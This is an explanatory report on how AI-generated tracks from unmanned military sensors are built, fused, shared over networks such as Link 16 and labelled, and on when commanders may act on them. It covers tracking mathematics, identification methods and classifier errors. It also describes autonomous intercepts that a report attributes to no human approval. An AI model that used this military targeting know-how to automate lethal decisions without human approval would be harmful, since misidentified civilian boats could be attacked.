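# When commanders may act on AI-generated tracks from unmanned systems

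## What a machine-made track is and what a commander uses it for

A track is a continuously updated estimate of where an object is, how it is moving and what it is. Radar operators used to plot tracks by hand, and a person near the sensor decided which blips belonged together and what the object was. On unmanned systems, meaning aircraft, vessels, vehicles and fixed sensors with no crew aboard, software increasingly does both jobs. The sensor detects something, a program follows it from one detection to the next, and a classifier (a program trained to sort images or signals into categories) labels it. A short message then carries the result to a headquarters or a warship, where a commander has to decide whether it is good enough to act on, which depends a good deal on the action. A track that justifies turning a camera towards an object may be much too weak to justify firing a missile at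 it. No single published doctrine sets out how strong a track must be for each kind of action.

In a hypothetical case, an unmanned vessel is scouting 30 km ahead of a frigate. It reports a small fast craft approaching and labels it an armed attack craft. The frigate's display shows the report as a symbol, with a line for the craft's heading and the label beside it. The craft is too far away for the frigate's lookouts to see, and the unmanned vessel has no one aboard to look.

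### The parts of a track

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008), an instruction on how American forces share their displays, defines a track as the representation of an object "whose position or characteristics are collated from sensors or other data sources". The object may be an aircraft, a ship, a missile or the location of a transmitter, and a track can also represent a military unit. Before a collated track appears as a symbol, software or staff have decided that separate detections came from the same thing.

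Anyone reading the track needs its position, its velocity (speed and direction), its identity and the time of its last update. Identity is the most ambiguous of these because it can mean either the kind of object or the side it belongs to. The label "armed attack craft" describes only the kind, because a neutral or friendly navy may own one.

Civil aviation has an example of such a record. In the message format of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, each track has a number, a time stamp counted from midnight, and a field for the code that the aircraft's transponder sends when a radar interrogates it. A single bit next to the code records whether the code has been validated. The format therefore distinguishes a reported identity from a checked one, at least for that code.

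The time stamp matters because a track can become less useful as it ages. The Joint Chiefs' instruction sorts data by age into real time (delayed only by transmission), near real time (also delayed by processing) and anything older. It directs users to treat the oldest tracks as last reported positions, "in the general vicinity", and to judge the acceptable age by how often the source ought to report. An hour-old track is probably still useful for a moored tanker but gives almost no information about where a fast craft is now.

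A track differs from a raw image because it already contains a conclusion drawn by a person or a program. An officer on the frigate who sees the image might notice that the supposed gun is a net hauler, but an officer who sees only the track cannot check the label "armed". A track also differs from a target recommendation, which proposes what to do. "Small fast craft, armed, closing" is a track, while "engage this contact first" is a recommendation. The line can blur, since labelling a contact a "threat" goes some way towards recommending action. Uses can also widen over time. STANAG 4676, the standard by which NATO members exchange tracking data, focused at first on situational awareness, with support for other kinds of mission to follow in phases.

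### The common operational picture

The common operational picture is a shared display that combines tracks from many sources with other information for several headquarters or crews to work from. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish it from the common tactical picture, which concentrates on where hostile, neutral and friendly forces are now and where they are heading. The operational picture takes selected tracks from the tactical one and adds plans, weather, supplies and intelligence, usually with more delay. A frigate captain facing an approaching fast craft uses the tactical picture, while an admiral ashore may see the same craft some time later on the operational picture, which is built for planning.

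A track passes through several stages between the sensor and the admiral. Local sites correlate reports, which means deciding whether two of them describe the same object, and then forward a filtered selection to a fusion centre for the whole theatre. When the same track arrives over two feeds, software merges the copies automatically, and staff merge the duplicates it misses. Each step can introduce errors, and the final symbol looks much the same whether the steps went well or badly. The instruction makes the operational community, not only its technicians, responsible for the quality of what the picture contains. This responsibility is hard to meet for automatic labels, because the officers who answer for a label may know little about how the software produced it.

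### Doctrine, policy and rules of engagement

Doctrine is a force's official guidance on how to operate, and commanders apply it with judgment. NATO's maritime doctrine, *AJP-3.1* (2025 edition), is typical. It lets the officer in tactical command decide whether to detach ships to counter a surface threat, keep the force together, or turn the whole force away, depending on how significant the threat is.

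Policy is binding, so if a defence ministry orders a senior review before any weapon of a certain kind enters service, a commander cannot set the order aside, even when circumstances seem to call for it.

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when and how military units may use force. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), an American reference for military lawyers, gives them three purposes: to guide deployed units on the use of force, to control the transition from peacetime to combat, and to help planning. The rules combine national policy, mission needs and the law, so they can be stricter than the law requires. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Commanders at every level then write rules for their own missions, which must comply with their superiors' rules and the law of armed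 conflict.

Doctrine may suggest that the frigate turn away based on the scout's report, and the captain needs little certainty to do so. But the same report may fall well short of what the rules of engagement require before anyone fires.

### What changes when nobody is aboard

When a crewed patrol boat reports an attack craft, the commander can question its captain, who can look again through binoculars, change the angle, and admit to being unsure. To check a report from an unmanned scout, the commander can order the vessel to look again or request the image, but both depend on the radio link.

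The data link from an unmanned system often has limited bandwidth. In SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy Dives Deep Into Data Density*, Mike Flanigan, chief executive of the boat builder Seasats, estimates that one small vessel produces hundreds of gigabytes a day, possibly more. That is too much to send over a military channel at sea. In AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy*, the retired Navy captain George Galdorisi proposes that onboard software select and transmit only what is vital for the decision-maker. This is sensible engineering, but the commander then depends on the software's selection, and the evidence behind a label may stay on the vessel until someone asks for it.

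Manufacturers now market this arrangement as an advantage. In October 2026, the American boat builder MARTAC fitted its unmanned vessels with SEA.AI's machine vision, which classifies contacts at the sensor "without anyone watching a video feed", according to Naval News' *MARTAC USVs Gain Real-Time Machine Vision from SEA.AI* (2026). This product description is not evidence of how often the labels are right.

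Operators also have less attention to give each contact as they handle more craft. Most of the US Navy's unmanned craft are still remotely piloted, according to AFCEA's article, which keeps a controller occupied the whole time, and warships have little room for controllers. So the Navy wants each person to handle more craft. Rear Admiral Michael Mattis, who commands a US task force for unmanned systems in Europe, said in Breaking Defense's *Navy uses European exercise to help evaluate unmanned vessels* that his team had controlled about twelve unmanned vessels and one aircraft at once from a single station. He did not say how many contacts they were reporting. If each of a dozen vessels reports several contacts, the operator has only moments for each and must rely mainly on its label.

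### Deployments so far

In April 2021 the US Pacific Fleet held an exercise off San Diego to try out unmanned systems alongside its ships. General Atomics flew an MQ-9, a large remotely piloted aircraft, which passed surface tracks from its own radar to Navy ships over Link 16, a radio network that American and allied forces use to exchange tracks. The aircraft also shared buoy positions and underwater contacts, and people on the ground operated its data link. Defense Advancement called this the first exchange of its kind between an unmanned aircraft and Navy surface ships, but its account quotes only the supplier of the link software. The automated step was turning radar tracks into network messages, and the account mentions no automatic labelling.

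At the end of the same exercise, on 25 April, the destroyer USS John Finn fired an SM-6 missile at a target well beyond its line of sight. Crewed and uncrewed systems had together established the track, according to the U.S. Navy's *Unmanned Battle Problem Missile Launch Integrates Manned and Unmanned Systems* (2021). Rear Admiral James Aiken, who commanded the exercise, said in Seapower's *Navy's Unmanned Systems Battle Problem Features All-Domain Sensing* that no sensor in the chain had transmitted anything. Crewed and uncrewed platforms and a space system located and identified the target, then followed it by the direction of its own emissions. The missile hit, but the method of fusing the reports was experimental, and the target barge carried features that made it easier to find, as TWZ's *Navy SM-6 Missile Successfully Hit A Target Barge* pointed out. In its statement, the Navy also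 did not specify how much software contributed to the identification. The test shows that a ship can fire on this kind of track when everyone knows a target is there, but it provides little evidence about using such tracks in waters full of fishing boats.

Some reports of unmanned vessels feeding a fleet's picture describe vessels that only report their own positions. MilitaryLeak's *US Naval Surface Warfare Center Outfits Unmanned Surface Vehicles with Its GCCS-M* describes how engineers put satellite trackers on four unmanned vessels at the Rim of the Pacific exercise in 2022. The trackers sent each vessel's time, position, course and speed to the US Third Fleet's common operational picture, so no program had to identify what was being tracked.

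In 2025 Lightfish, a 12-foot vessel made by Seasats, crossed the Atlantic from South Carolina to Portugal in 63 days. Naval watch floors in different time zones took turns monitoring it during their working days. SIGNAL Media reports that each could see the vessel's position, camera feed and data, which were meant to help the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, make decisions. Onboard software detected objects by camera and steered around obstacles. On a separate voyage from San Diego to Japan, the vessel's AI-enabled sensors alerted the company's team to an approaching Chinese destroyer. This is close to the frigate's situation, except that the people ashore had time and nobody was considering whether to fire.

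The most automated case is a 2025 demonstration organised by the US Joint Staff. Three unmanned vessels carried cameras, infrared sensors and radar, and software on each detected, classified and tracked mock threat vessels without sending the raw data elsewhere. When one vessel confirmed a contact of interest, it messaged the others over a radio mesh, and all three accelerated into formation to intercept. AFCEA's article mentions no person approving that step and gives no count of missed or mislabelled vessels. Its author works for a Navy research centre and argues for more such trials.

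### From looking to firing

The frigate's captain can use the scout's report in several ways. The least risky is to point another sensor at the craft, for instance by sending a helicopter or ordering the scout closer. If the label is wrong, the ship has wasted only some fuel and the crew's attention. The captain can also alter course, which takes time and may mean losing the ship's place in a formation, or warn the craft by radio, which does little harm if it turns out to be a fishing boat.

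Jamming is harder to classify because it destroys nothing but can cut off a civilian boat's communications and reveal where the frigate is. NATO's doctrine for joint operations, *AJP-3*, defines "fires" as the use of weapon systems for a lethal or non-lethal effect and includes systems that employ electromagnetic energy, so a commander should not assume that jamming falls outside the rules for using weapons. Firing a missile or a gun is the only choice on the list that cannot be reversed.

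Passing the track on is also a decision, though it rarely feels like one. Once the frigate shares the label "armed attack craft" with other ships, their captains may act on it knowing even less about where it came from.

*AJP-3.1* observes that many kinds of sensor can detect a ship, but that identifying a particular vessel with enough certainty to engage it is often difficult. A track will therefore often be good enough for lower-stakes decisions well before it is good enough for a decision to engage. How much certainty each decision needs is a separate question.

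### Approving and supervising

A person may have to approve these actions before they happen, or may supervise a system that acts by itself and step in to stop it. Military writers often call the first arrangement "in the loop" and the second "on the loop", but the meanings vary. Galdorisi, for example, uses "in the loop" for a controller who is driving the boat.

If the person is busy, asleep or unsure, the frigate holds its fire under approval, but the system carries on under supervision. Supervision is tolerable for steering round a buoy, where delay is dangerous and mistakes are mostly small, but it is much harder to defend for a weapon aimed at a craft that nobody has seen.

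One operation can contain both. Even if the frigate's captain must approve every shot, the scout detects the craft, follows it and labels it armed without anyone's approval, and the captain relies on that label when deciding whether to fire. An account of human control that covers only the decision to fire leaves out the earlier steps, where a mistake is most likely to begin.

Supervision also needs a working link. In October 2026 the US Navy sent an unmanned surface vessel to sea with a carrier strike group for the first time, without disclosing which vessel it was or what it carried. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* discusses what happens to such craft if the ship controlling them is lost. Even a radio failure just after the scout's report would cause problems for the frigate's crew. Nobody could request the image or send the scout closer, and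 the display would keep showing the last reported position of an "armed attack craft" as it became out of date.

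## How an unmanned system's detections become a shared track

Software turns the scout's sensor data into a symbol on the frigate's display in five steps. It detects objects, matches each detection to a track it already holds, predicts and updates the track, fuses the result with reports from other sensors, and publishes it on a network. Each step normally works only on the output of the one before, so an early mistake carries through to the later steps.

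| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Common failures | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Images, radar echoes | Detections, each with a position and a time | Missed objects, false detections | Learned from data (cameras); statistical thresholds (radar) |
| Match | New detections, existing tracks | Pairs of detections and tracks | Two objects swapped, two tracks for one object | Mostly statistical |
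| Predict and update | Last estimate, new measurement | New position and speed, with an error for each | Late data, unexpected turns | Statistical (Kalman filter) |
| Fuse | Estimates from several sensors | One combined estimate | Misaligned sensors, double counting | Statistical |
| Publish | The local track | A short network message | Duplicates, delay, lost detail | Fixed rules |

Unmanned systems use machine learning mainly in camera detectors and in the classifiers that label the detections. The other steps mostly use statistical methods that engineers developed for radar. The Kalman filter, for example, dates from 1960. Some newer trackers also learn to match objects by their appearance from one video frame to the next. An engineer can list a Kalman filter's assumptions and check each one, but has to test a neural network to find out how it handles a kind of boat that was not in its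 training images.

### Detecting objects

A detector has to find a few objects in a very large amount of data. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) describes a processor that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built for a US Navy air-search radar. In difficult conditions, one turn of the antenna could produce 20 million samples. Thresholds that adapted to the surroundings cut these to about 4,000 hits. Software then rejected interference, which left about 1,200 hits, and merged neighbouring hits into about 900 contacts. From those it made 140 track updates.

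If the designer sets the detection threshold too low, waves and rain produce false detections, but if it is too high, the radar misses small boats. Before the new processor arrived, operators often turned down the radar's sensitivity to keep false tracks off their displays, and training exercises showed that some threatening aircraft and missiles then went undetected. Lee and colleagues report that the processor held false tracks to about one at a time, even when the total was 300 or more. That figure is for an air-search radar. A scout at sea level may do much worse, because small boats are harder to pick out among waves.

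The detector on the scout's camera is usually a neural network. It draws a box around part of the image and attaches a score, and the designer again chooses a threshold. Glare and spray can cause false detections, but a patch of glare rarely moves as a boat would, so tracking software usually waits for several consistent detections before it starts a track. This delays the track slightly and doesn't filter out errors that repeat. If the network mistakes a drifting buoy for a boat in every frame, the detections will be consistent and the software will start a track.

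### Matching detections to tracks

Suppose the scout is already tracking the fast craft when its sensors deliver three new detections. The software has to work out which of them, if any, came from the craft. It predicts where the craft should be by now and considers only detections within a certain distance of that point. Engineers call this region a gate.

Mao, Li and Zhu (2017), in *Research on Key Technologies of Network Centric System Distributed Target Track Fusion*, calculate the size of the gate from the measurement error, the prediction error, and an allowance for how sharply the object might manoeuvre. The gate shrinks as successive radar sweeps improve the prediction. If the prediction error has a standard deviation of 300 m and the measurement error has one of 200 m, the combined standard deviation is √(300² + 200²), or about 361 m. Roughly two-thirds of actual errors are smaller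 than one standard deviation. A gate that catches the right detection 95% of the time then has to extend about 700 m either side of the prediction. In a fishing fleet with boats 500 m apart, several boats will fall inside it.

The simplest software matches each track to the nearest detection. Better methods look for the best set of pairs across all tracks, or keep several possible pairings until later detections show which is right. None of these methods can separate two boats too close together for the sensor to resolve. *From NTDS to JADC2*, a 2026 blog commentary on naval sensor fusion, points out that after two tracks cross, even the best method may do no better than chance at telling which detection belongs to which track.

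If the software matches detections to the wrong tracks, it can swap two vessels' tracks, along with the information attached to them. The label "armed attack craft" then follows a trawler, while the real attack craft continues under the trawler's track number. This is worse than losing the track, because nothing on the display looks wrong. Designers can make swaps rarer by tightening the gate, but the software will then reject some genuine detections of the attack craft and start a second track from them, so the frigate's display would show two attack craft where there is one.

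### Predicting and updating

Once the software has matched a detection to the track, it has two positions for the same craft, the new measurement and a prediction made by moving the last estimate forward at the last known speed. The Kalman filter averages the two, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller error.

In one dimension the arithmetic is short. Suppose the prediction puts the craft 10,000 m from the scout, with an error of 300 m, and the radar measures 10,260 m, with an error of 200 m. The filter works with variances, which are the squares of these errors, and begins by calculating a weight called the gain:

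gain = predicted variance ÷ (predicted variance + measurement variance)
= 90,000 ÷ 130,000 ≈ 0.69

The new position is the prediction plus the gain times the difference between measurement and prediction. Here that is 10,000 + 0.69 × 260, or about 10,180 m. The new variance is (1 − gain) × 90,000, or about 27,700, so the updated error is its square root, about 166 m. The combined estimate is more accurate than either the prediction or the measurement if their errors are independent and both error figures are realistic.

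Without new data, the error grows again. Suppose the filter's estimate of the craft's speed is accurate to within 5 m/s, and the scout then loses sight of the craft for 60 seconds. The speed error adds 5 × 60 = 300 m of uncertainty. If it is independent of the 166 m position error, the total is √(166² + 300²), or about 343 m, roughly double the error a minute earlier. In practice, a filter's position and speed errors tend to be positively correlated, which makes the total larger, up to 166 + 300 = 466 m in the worst case.

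All of this assumes the craft holds its course. At 40 knots it covers more than 1,200 m in a minute, so if it turned sharply just after the last detection, it could be well over a kilometre from its predicted position a minute later. Designers allow for manoeuvres by adding extra uncertainty to each prediction. If they add too little, the filter is slow to follow a turn, and if they add too much, the track jumps with every noisy measurement.

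Late data cause a related error. A measurement that takes 20 seconds to arrive gives the craft's position 20 seconds ago. At 40 knots, the craft has since moved about 400 m. Software can correct for this if the measurement includes the time the sensor made it. If that time is missing, or the scout's clock is wrong, the software treats an old position as current.

### Fusing reports from several sensors

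Data fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate. The frigate might fuse the scout's track with radar data from its helicopter, and if the two sensors' errors are independent, the arithmetic is the same as in the Kalman update. But the software must first establish that both reports describe the same craft, which depends on having consistent data on each sensor's position and orientation.

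If the helicopter's radar is misaligned by half a degree, it will place a craft 30 km away about 260 m to one side. Averaging more measurements does not help, because the radar makes the same error every time. According to Lee and colleagues, American ships that shared tracks in the 1980s sometimes produced several for a single aircraft, because they knew their own positions only to within a few miles and their rotating radars were often misaligned with north.

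The Navy's remedy was gridlock, in which every unit aligns its coordinates with those of one reference unit. Software measures the misalignment from tracks that both units hold, but it can't identify those tracks until the units are aligned. The laboratory's program solved this problem with a rough search for the shift and rotation that made the two pictures fit best, then refined the result with a Kalman filter. After alignment, the program matched at least 98% of tracks correctly and made false matches in under 1% of cases. These rates are good, but a picture with 200 tracks would still contain a few errors.

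Satellite navigation has removed most of the error in ships' own positions. *From NTDS to JADC2* argues that jamming could bring this error back, particularly for aircraft, and that the track data AI systems receive would not show it. The argument probably applies to small unmanned vessels too, since they are unlikely to carry the expensive inertial navigation equipment that larger warships can fall back on.

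### Counting the same evidence twice

Fusion software can also make errors when its inputs agree. Suppose the scout sends its track, with an error of 166 m, to both the frigate and a headquarters ashore. The headquarters adds the track to the common operational picture and sends that picture back to the frigate. The frigate's software now holds two reports of the craft, one from the scout and one from headquarters, which match closely because both contain the scout's track.

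If the software treats two copies of the same report as independent, it halves the variance, and the stated error falls from 166 m to 166 ÷ √2, or about 117 m. Nobody has observed the craft again, so the true error is still 166 m. A range calculated to contain the craft 95% of the time would contain it only about 83% of the time. With two further copies, the stated error would be 83 m. As the stated error shrinks, so does the gate, the area around the track within which the software accepts new detections. Eventually the software starts rejecting genuine detections that fall outside it.

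This is double counting, and software can avoid it only if it knows what the two reports have in common. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, is a method for cases where nobody knows. Ordinary fusion adds up the inverses of the two variances, P₁ and P₂:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them, with a weight w between 0 and 1 that the software chooses to make the resulting error as small as possible:

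1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

If the second report is a copy of the first, P₁ and P₂ are equal, so the result is P₁ whatever the weight, and the error stays at 166 m. However much evidence the reports share, the method never understates the error as long as the error stated for each input is realistic. It therefore does not protect against a misaligned radar if the stated error leaves out the misalignment.

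Covariance intersection also discards real improvements. If the two reports had come from separate sensors, the correct error would have been about 117 m, but the method would still have given 166 m. In one dimension, it never does better than the more accurate of its inputs. It does help in two dimensions when sensors have different weaknesses. Suppose the scout fixes the craft to within 100 m east–west but only 400 m north–south, and the helicopter does the reverse. Treating the reports as independent gives an error of about 97 m in each direction, while covariance intersection gives about 137 m. That is considerably better than the 400 m error each report has in its weaker direction, but about 40 m worse than if the reports were known to come from separate sensors.

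The alternative is to keep a record of which measurements went into each track, so that software can recognise and ignore repeated measurements. The fused estimate then loses no accuracy, but every message has to carry the record and every system on the network has to preserve it. Covariance intersection also needs a full description of each report's error, which older sensors on tactical networks often do not send.

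### Publishing the track on Link 16

Link 16 avoids some of these problems by letting only one unit report each track. It also sends very little data about each track. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), a manufacturer's guide, explains that units take turns transmitting in 128 time slots a second, and that each slot carries at most twelve 70-bit words. Those 840 bits are enough for a position, course, speed and identity, but far too few for a picture of the craft.

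When a unit starts a track, it assigns a number from a block reserved for it. Other units use this number to refer to the object, for instance when they change its identity or announce that they are engaging it. If two numbers turn out to belong to the same object, a correlation message specifies which to keep.

Mao and colleagues describe a design based on Link 16 in which the first unit to detect an object reports it. Another unit takes over if its own track is at least two quality levels higher than the reporting unit's, or if it has heard no report on the object for a set time, such as 12 seconds. The track number stays the same in either case.

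Track quality is a number that describes how accurate a track's position is. According to the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), an American guide to Link 16, it runs from 0 to 15, and the top value requires an accuracy better than 50 feet. Zero indicates that the track is not in real time. The scale covers only position, so a track with a quality of 15 can still be misidentified, such as a fishing boat labeled "armed attack craft".

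This affects who reports the craft to the fleet. Suppose the frigate's helicopter arrives and its crew can see fishing nets on deck. Under the rules that Mao and colleagues describe, the scout keeps reporting the track unless the helicopter's position for it is two levels better, regardless of what the crew can see. The crew must correct the label separately, by voice or with a track management message, and someone has to accept the correction.

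The scale is also coarse. Mao and colleagues define each level by the radius of a circle that contains the object with 95% probability at the time of the report. In their table, level 9 covers radii from roughly 180 m to 1.1 km. If the errors from the Kalman example apply in both directions, the track's radius is about 410 m just after the update and about 840 m a minute later. Both are level 9, so the error could double without changing the level. In their simulations, tracks from an accurate radar stayed at level 8 to 9 even when the target manoeuvred. Tracks from a radar with slower sweeps and errors two and a half to three times larger varied between levels 7 and 9, dropping while the track was new and when the target manoeuvred.

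Such rules can keep the ship with the best radar from reporting, as happened on Link 11, the predecessor of Link 16. There, too, the first unit to report an aircraft kept the job until its track quality fell and another unit's was two levels higher. Link 11 based quality on how often a radar updated, not on how accurate it was. Lee and colleagues recount that when cruisers with the much better Aegis radar joined the fleet in 1983, other ships often reported aircraft first and so kept the cruisers from reporting them. The Navy then let staff cap the quality each ship could report, so that the ship with the best radar would get the job. This worked, but a quality number that staff set to manage reporting does not measure accuracy.

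Radio conditions added further errors. In data from 20 naval operations, Link 11 connected units reliably only 61% of the time, and the lost messages led to several tracks for the same aircraft. Sending on several frequencies at once raised the figure to 97%. Ships also interpreted the standard for matching tracks differently, which caused new problems until a team rewrote the rules for much of the fleet, according to CNA's *Navy Interoperability*.

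Sharing tracks can bring large benefits. In the mid-1990s the US Air Force flew more than 12,000 sorties in mock combat to compare F-15 fighters that shared a picture over Link 16 with F-15s that had only voice radio. RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005) reports that the fighters with Link 16 had about two and a half times the kill ratio of those without it, both by day and by night. Crewed radar aircraft directed the fighters in every case, and the largest fights involved 24 aircraft. The result does not show how pilots would fare with tracks from unmanned sensors or among civilian traffic.

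### Sharing measurements instead of tracks

Ships on Link 16 exchange finished tracks. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) instead lets ships exchange the radar measurements behind the tracks, and each ship does its own tracking. *From NTDS to JADC2* describes the measurements as unfiltered and the tracking algorithms as identical on every unit, so ships that start from the same data should produce the same tracks.

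Sharing measurements instead of finished tracks deals with several of the problems above. When two ships each build a track from their own radar, each makes its own matching decisions and accumulates its own errors, and software that receives only the finished tracks cannot undo them. Given the measurements, it can use a good observation from one ship to correct a poor prediction on another. Double counting also becomes much less likely, because each measurement has a known source and time and enters the calculation once.

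Lee and colleagues report that CEC substantially improves the accuracy, continuity and consistent identification of tracks, and gives all the ships that have it a nearly identical picture. They worked at the laboratory that developed the system, so an outside assessment would carry more weight. The Navy does trust CEC enough to let a ship launch a missile and guide it to the target on data from other units, without ever detecting the target itself.

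CEC still needs gridlock, since a misaligned radar produces misplaced measurements. The ships also share algorithms, so if these match a detection to the wrong track, the same error will appear on every ship, and a captain who checks with a neighbouring ship will find the same result on its display.

Sharing raw measurements also needs more communications capacity than an unmanned vessel is likely to have. The radar processor described earlier handled about 900 contacts for every 140 track updates. CEC sends only the measurements that belong to tracks, over its own data link, but these are still more data than a list of tracks. For a scout that relies on a camera, the equivalent of a raw measurement is an image. Small unmanned vessels will therefore probably keep sending finished tracks most of the time, despite their weaknesses.

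### Measuring the quality of a shared picture

The Joint SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) set out standard measures for American forces' shared picture of aircraft and cruise missiles. The same arithmetic works for boats. Suppose that 20 boats are in the area and the display shows 22 tracks. Eighteen boats have a track, two of these also have a duplicate, and the other two tracks are false.

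| Measure | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of real objects with at least one track | 18 of 20 boats: 90% |
| Clarity | Tracks per tracked object; share of tracks with no object behind them | 20 tracks for 18 boats: 1.11; 2 false tracks in 22: 9% |
| Continuity | How often an object's track number changes | Four numbers in an hour: three changes an hour |
| Position accuracy | Root-mean-square distance between tracks and objects | Errors of 100 m and 400 m: about 292 m |
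| Identity accuracy | Share of tracked objects with the correct identity | 12 of 18 boats: 67% |

Track continuity matters because information about an object is attached to its track number, so a boat that gets a new number may lose the identity already established for it. The Joint SIAP System Engineering Task Force set no single standard for position accuracy because the need varies with the task. Keeping a general picture requires only enough accuracy to match tracks correctly, while using another unit's data to fire at a target requires the most.

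Identity accuracy depends on whether unidentified objects are counted. If three of the 18 boats have no identity yet and the software has identified 12 of the other 15 correctly, its accuracy is 80% of the boats it identified but 67% of all the boats. A supplier and a critic may therefore quote different figures for the same picture. To distinguish the two measures, the task force separately measured how many objects had any identity at all. It also scored friendly, hostile and neutral objects separately. This is useful because a good overall figure can hide poor results for civilian boats.

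Another measure, commonality, is the share of tracks that every participant holds with the same number, position and identity. It doesn't measure whether the shared identity is right, so it can be perfect even when every ship in the force displays the trawler as an attack craft. The default tolerances were also generous, at several miles in position and 20,000 feet in altitude.

The task force did not measure timeliness separately. It reasoned that late data would show up as lower completeness, clarity and accuracy, and the official requirement for timeliness was still blank. This is sensible for engineers comparing whole systems, but a captain needs to know the age of a particular track, which an average over a whole exercise cannot show.

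Calculating these scores also requires knowing where the objects really are, which is possible in trials with instrumented targets but much harder at sea among vessels that nobody controls. The task force suggested comparing participants' pictures instead. This can expose disagreements, but agreement proves little when both pictures come from the same scout. The frigate's captain will normally have no completeness or identity score for the picture in front of him.

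### What the commander can no longer see

By the time the fast craft appears as a symbol on the frigate's display, most of the information about how it got there has been lost. The most serious loss is provenance, the record of which sensors, software and people produced a piece of information, and when. A track can keep the same number when a different unit starts reporting it, so the symbol's position may come from the helicopter's radar and its label from the scout's classifier. The display then shows a high track quality beside the label, although that rating comes from the radar and is unrelated to the label.

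Relaying a detection can hide its source. On Link 16, a fighter can pass targets to its controlling unit, which tries to match them to tracks it already holds and reports any new ones itself. If a ship handles contacts from its unmanned vessels in the same way, the rest of the fleet will see a ship's track and may assume that people on the ship have seen the contact themselves. Moving a track to a different network can remove more information, and Wood, Garza and colleagues (2022) warn in *Common Message Sets Across Data Links* that a track may lose most of its properties when it leaves its original link.

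A track's age is also easy to miss. Many displays move a symbol along its last known course between reports, so it looks the same whether the last detection was two seconds or a minute ago. The quality number describes accuracy at the time of the report, and a time stamp may record when the message was sent rather than when the camera saw the craft. After several relays, a captain might see a recent time next to an old observation.

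The message also normally omits the alternatives the software rejected. If three boats were inside the gate and the software chose one by a narrow margin, only that one is reported. The captain also cannot tell how many sensors have detected the craft. The scout's report and the matching entry in the common operational picture look like confirmation from two sources, even when both came from a single detection.

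Sending all the evidence with every track would overwhelm the network. Going by the slot sizes Northrop Grumman gives, a one-megabyte photograph would fill a Link 16 net for more than a minute, but a 20-kilobyte crop showing only the craft would take about a second and a half. Link 16 has a message type for images, so the frigate's captain could in principle ask for the crop and look at the supposed gun before deciding what to do.

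## How a track is identified and what its confidence score means

The label "armed attack craft" on the frigate's display is an inference from one source, the scout's camera. A force can identify an object in several other ways, and each leaves different things unknown.

### Where an identity comes from

| Source | What it can show | Why it may be missing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | The object carries a working friendly transponder | Transponder off, faulty or never fitted | Stolen codes; faults in the ship's own equipment |
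| AIS or ADS-B broadcast | What the sender states about itself | Switched off, or not required | Typing errors, false names, false positions |
| Emissions | The type of radar or radio on board | Transmitter off | Widely sold equipment; decoys that imitate a signal |
| Behaviour | Whether the movement suits the supposed type | Track too short | Attackers who move like normal traffic; innocent boats in a hurry |
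| Image classifier | Resemblance to a type in its training images | Fog, distance, darkness | Disguise; types it has never seen |

Identification friend or foe (IFF) comes closer to proof than any other method, but it can only show that a contact is friendly. A ship or aircraft sends a coded radio challenge, and a friendly transponder answers with a code that an enemy cannot easily forge. A missing reply is much weaker evidence, because the transponder may be off or the challenging ship's IFF equipment may have failed, as happened aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024. Fishing boats carry no military transponder, so the frigate would get no reply from the fast craft whether it was hostile or harmless.

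Ships also broadcast their name, type and position over the automatic identification system (AIS). *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a study of how ports might spot disguised attack boats, explains that international rules require AIS on larger vessels and passenger ships but not on small craft. Crews enter the name and vessel type by hand, often unreliably, and some falsify them. An attacker can also transmit nothing, as many legitimate small boats do. *DarkVesselNet* (2026), which covers the search for non-transmitting vessels in satellite radar images, treats a detection with no matching AIS track as a reason for human review, and warns that the missing match cannot establish the vessel's legal status. ADS-B, the equivalent system for aircraft, has the same weakness because the information comes from the aircraft and the receiver has no built-in way to authenticate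 it.

A passive receiver can compare a vessel's radar or radio signals with a library of known transmitters. A match identifies the transmitter but may not show what type of vessel is carrying it, since a patrol boat and a trawler can use the same commercial navigation radar.

Behaviour is harder to fake, because the attacker eventually has to approach. Reifschneider tested a check that identifies the type of boat from a camera and its movement from radar, then raises an alarm if boats of that type rarely move that way. No recorded tracks of real attacks are public, so the study used a week of AIS tracks from harmless vessels off the US coast. It kept each vessel's real approach up to a chosen distance from a protected site and replaced the rest with a simulated attack. For attackers disguised as pleasure craft, raising an alarm when a boat moved towards the site faster than 10.9 knots caught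 94–95% of straight runs at 15 to 20 knots that began within 4 nautical miles. A limit on speed alone caught only about 12%.

An attacker who knows about the check can approach slowly or at an angle to avoid triggering it. Staying under the closing limit from 6 nautical miles out takes at least 31 minutes, which gives the defender longer to look. The two limits together also raised an alarm on 12.3% of harmless approaches by pleasure craft, so a busy marina would produce many false alarms on a summer afternoon.

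### Accurate positions with wrong identities

Software can locate a vessel correctly and still get its type wrong. Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, trained a detector on satellite images of harbours and busy coasts, in which an expert had marked 43 classes of vessel. It found 84% of the 1,596 vessels in the test images, but gave the wrong type to one in seven of those it found.

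The team next compressed the network to run on the kind of low-power processor a satellite could carry. The share of vessels it found fell to 76%, largely because its scores had dropped. Of the vessels both versions found, three-quarters got a lower score from the compressed one, although the images were identical. A navy that tests a classifier on a large computer and then installs it on a small boat could see a similar drop in scores, so it should set the threshold again on the boat's hardware.

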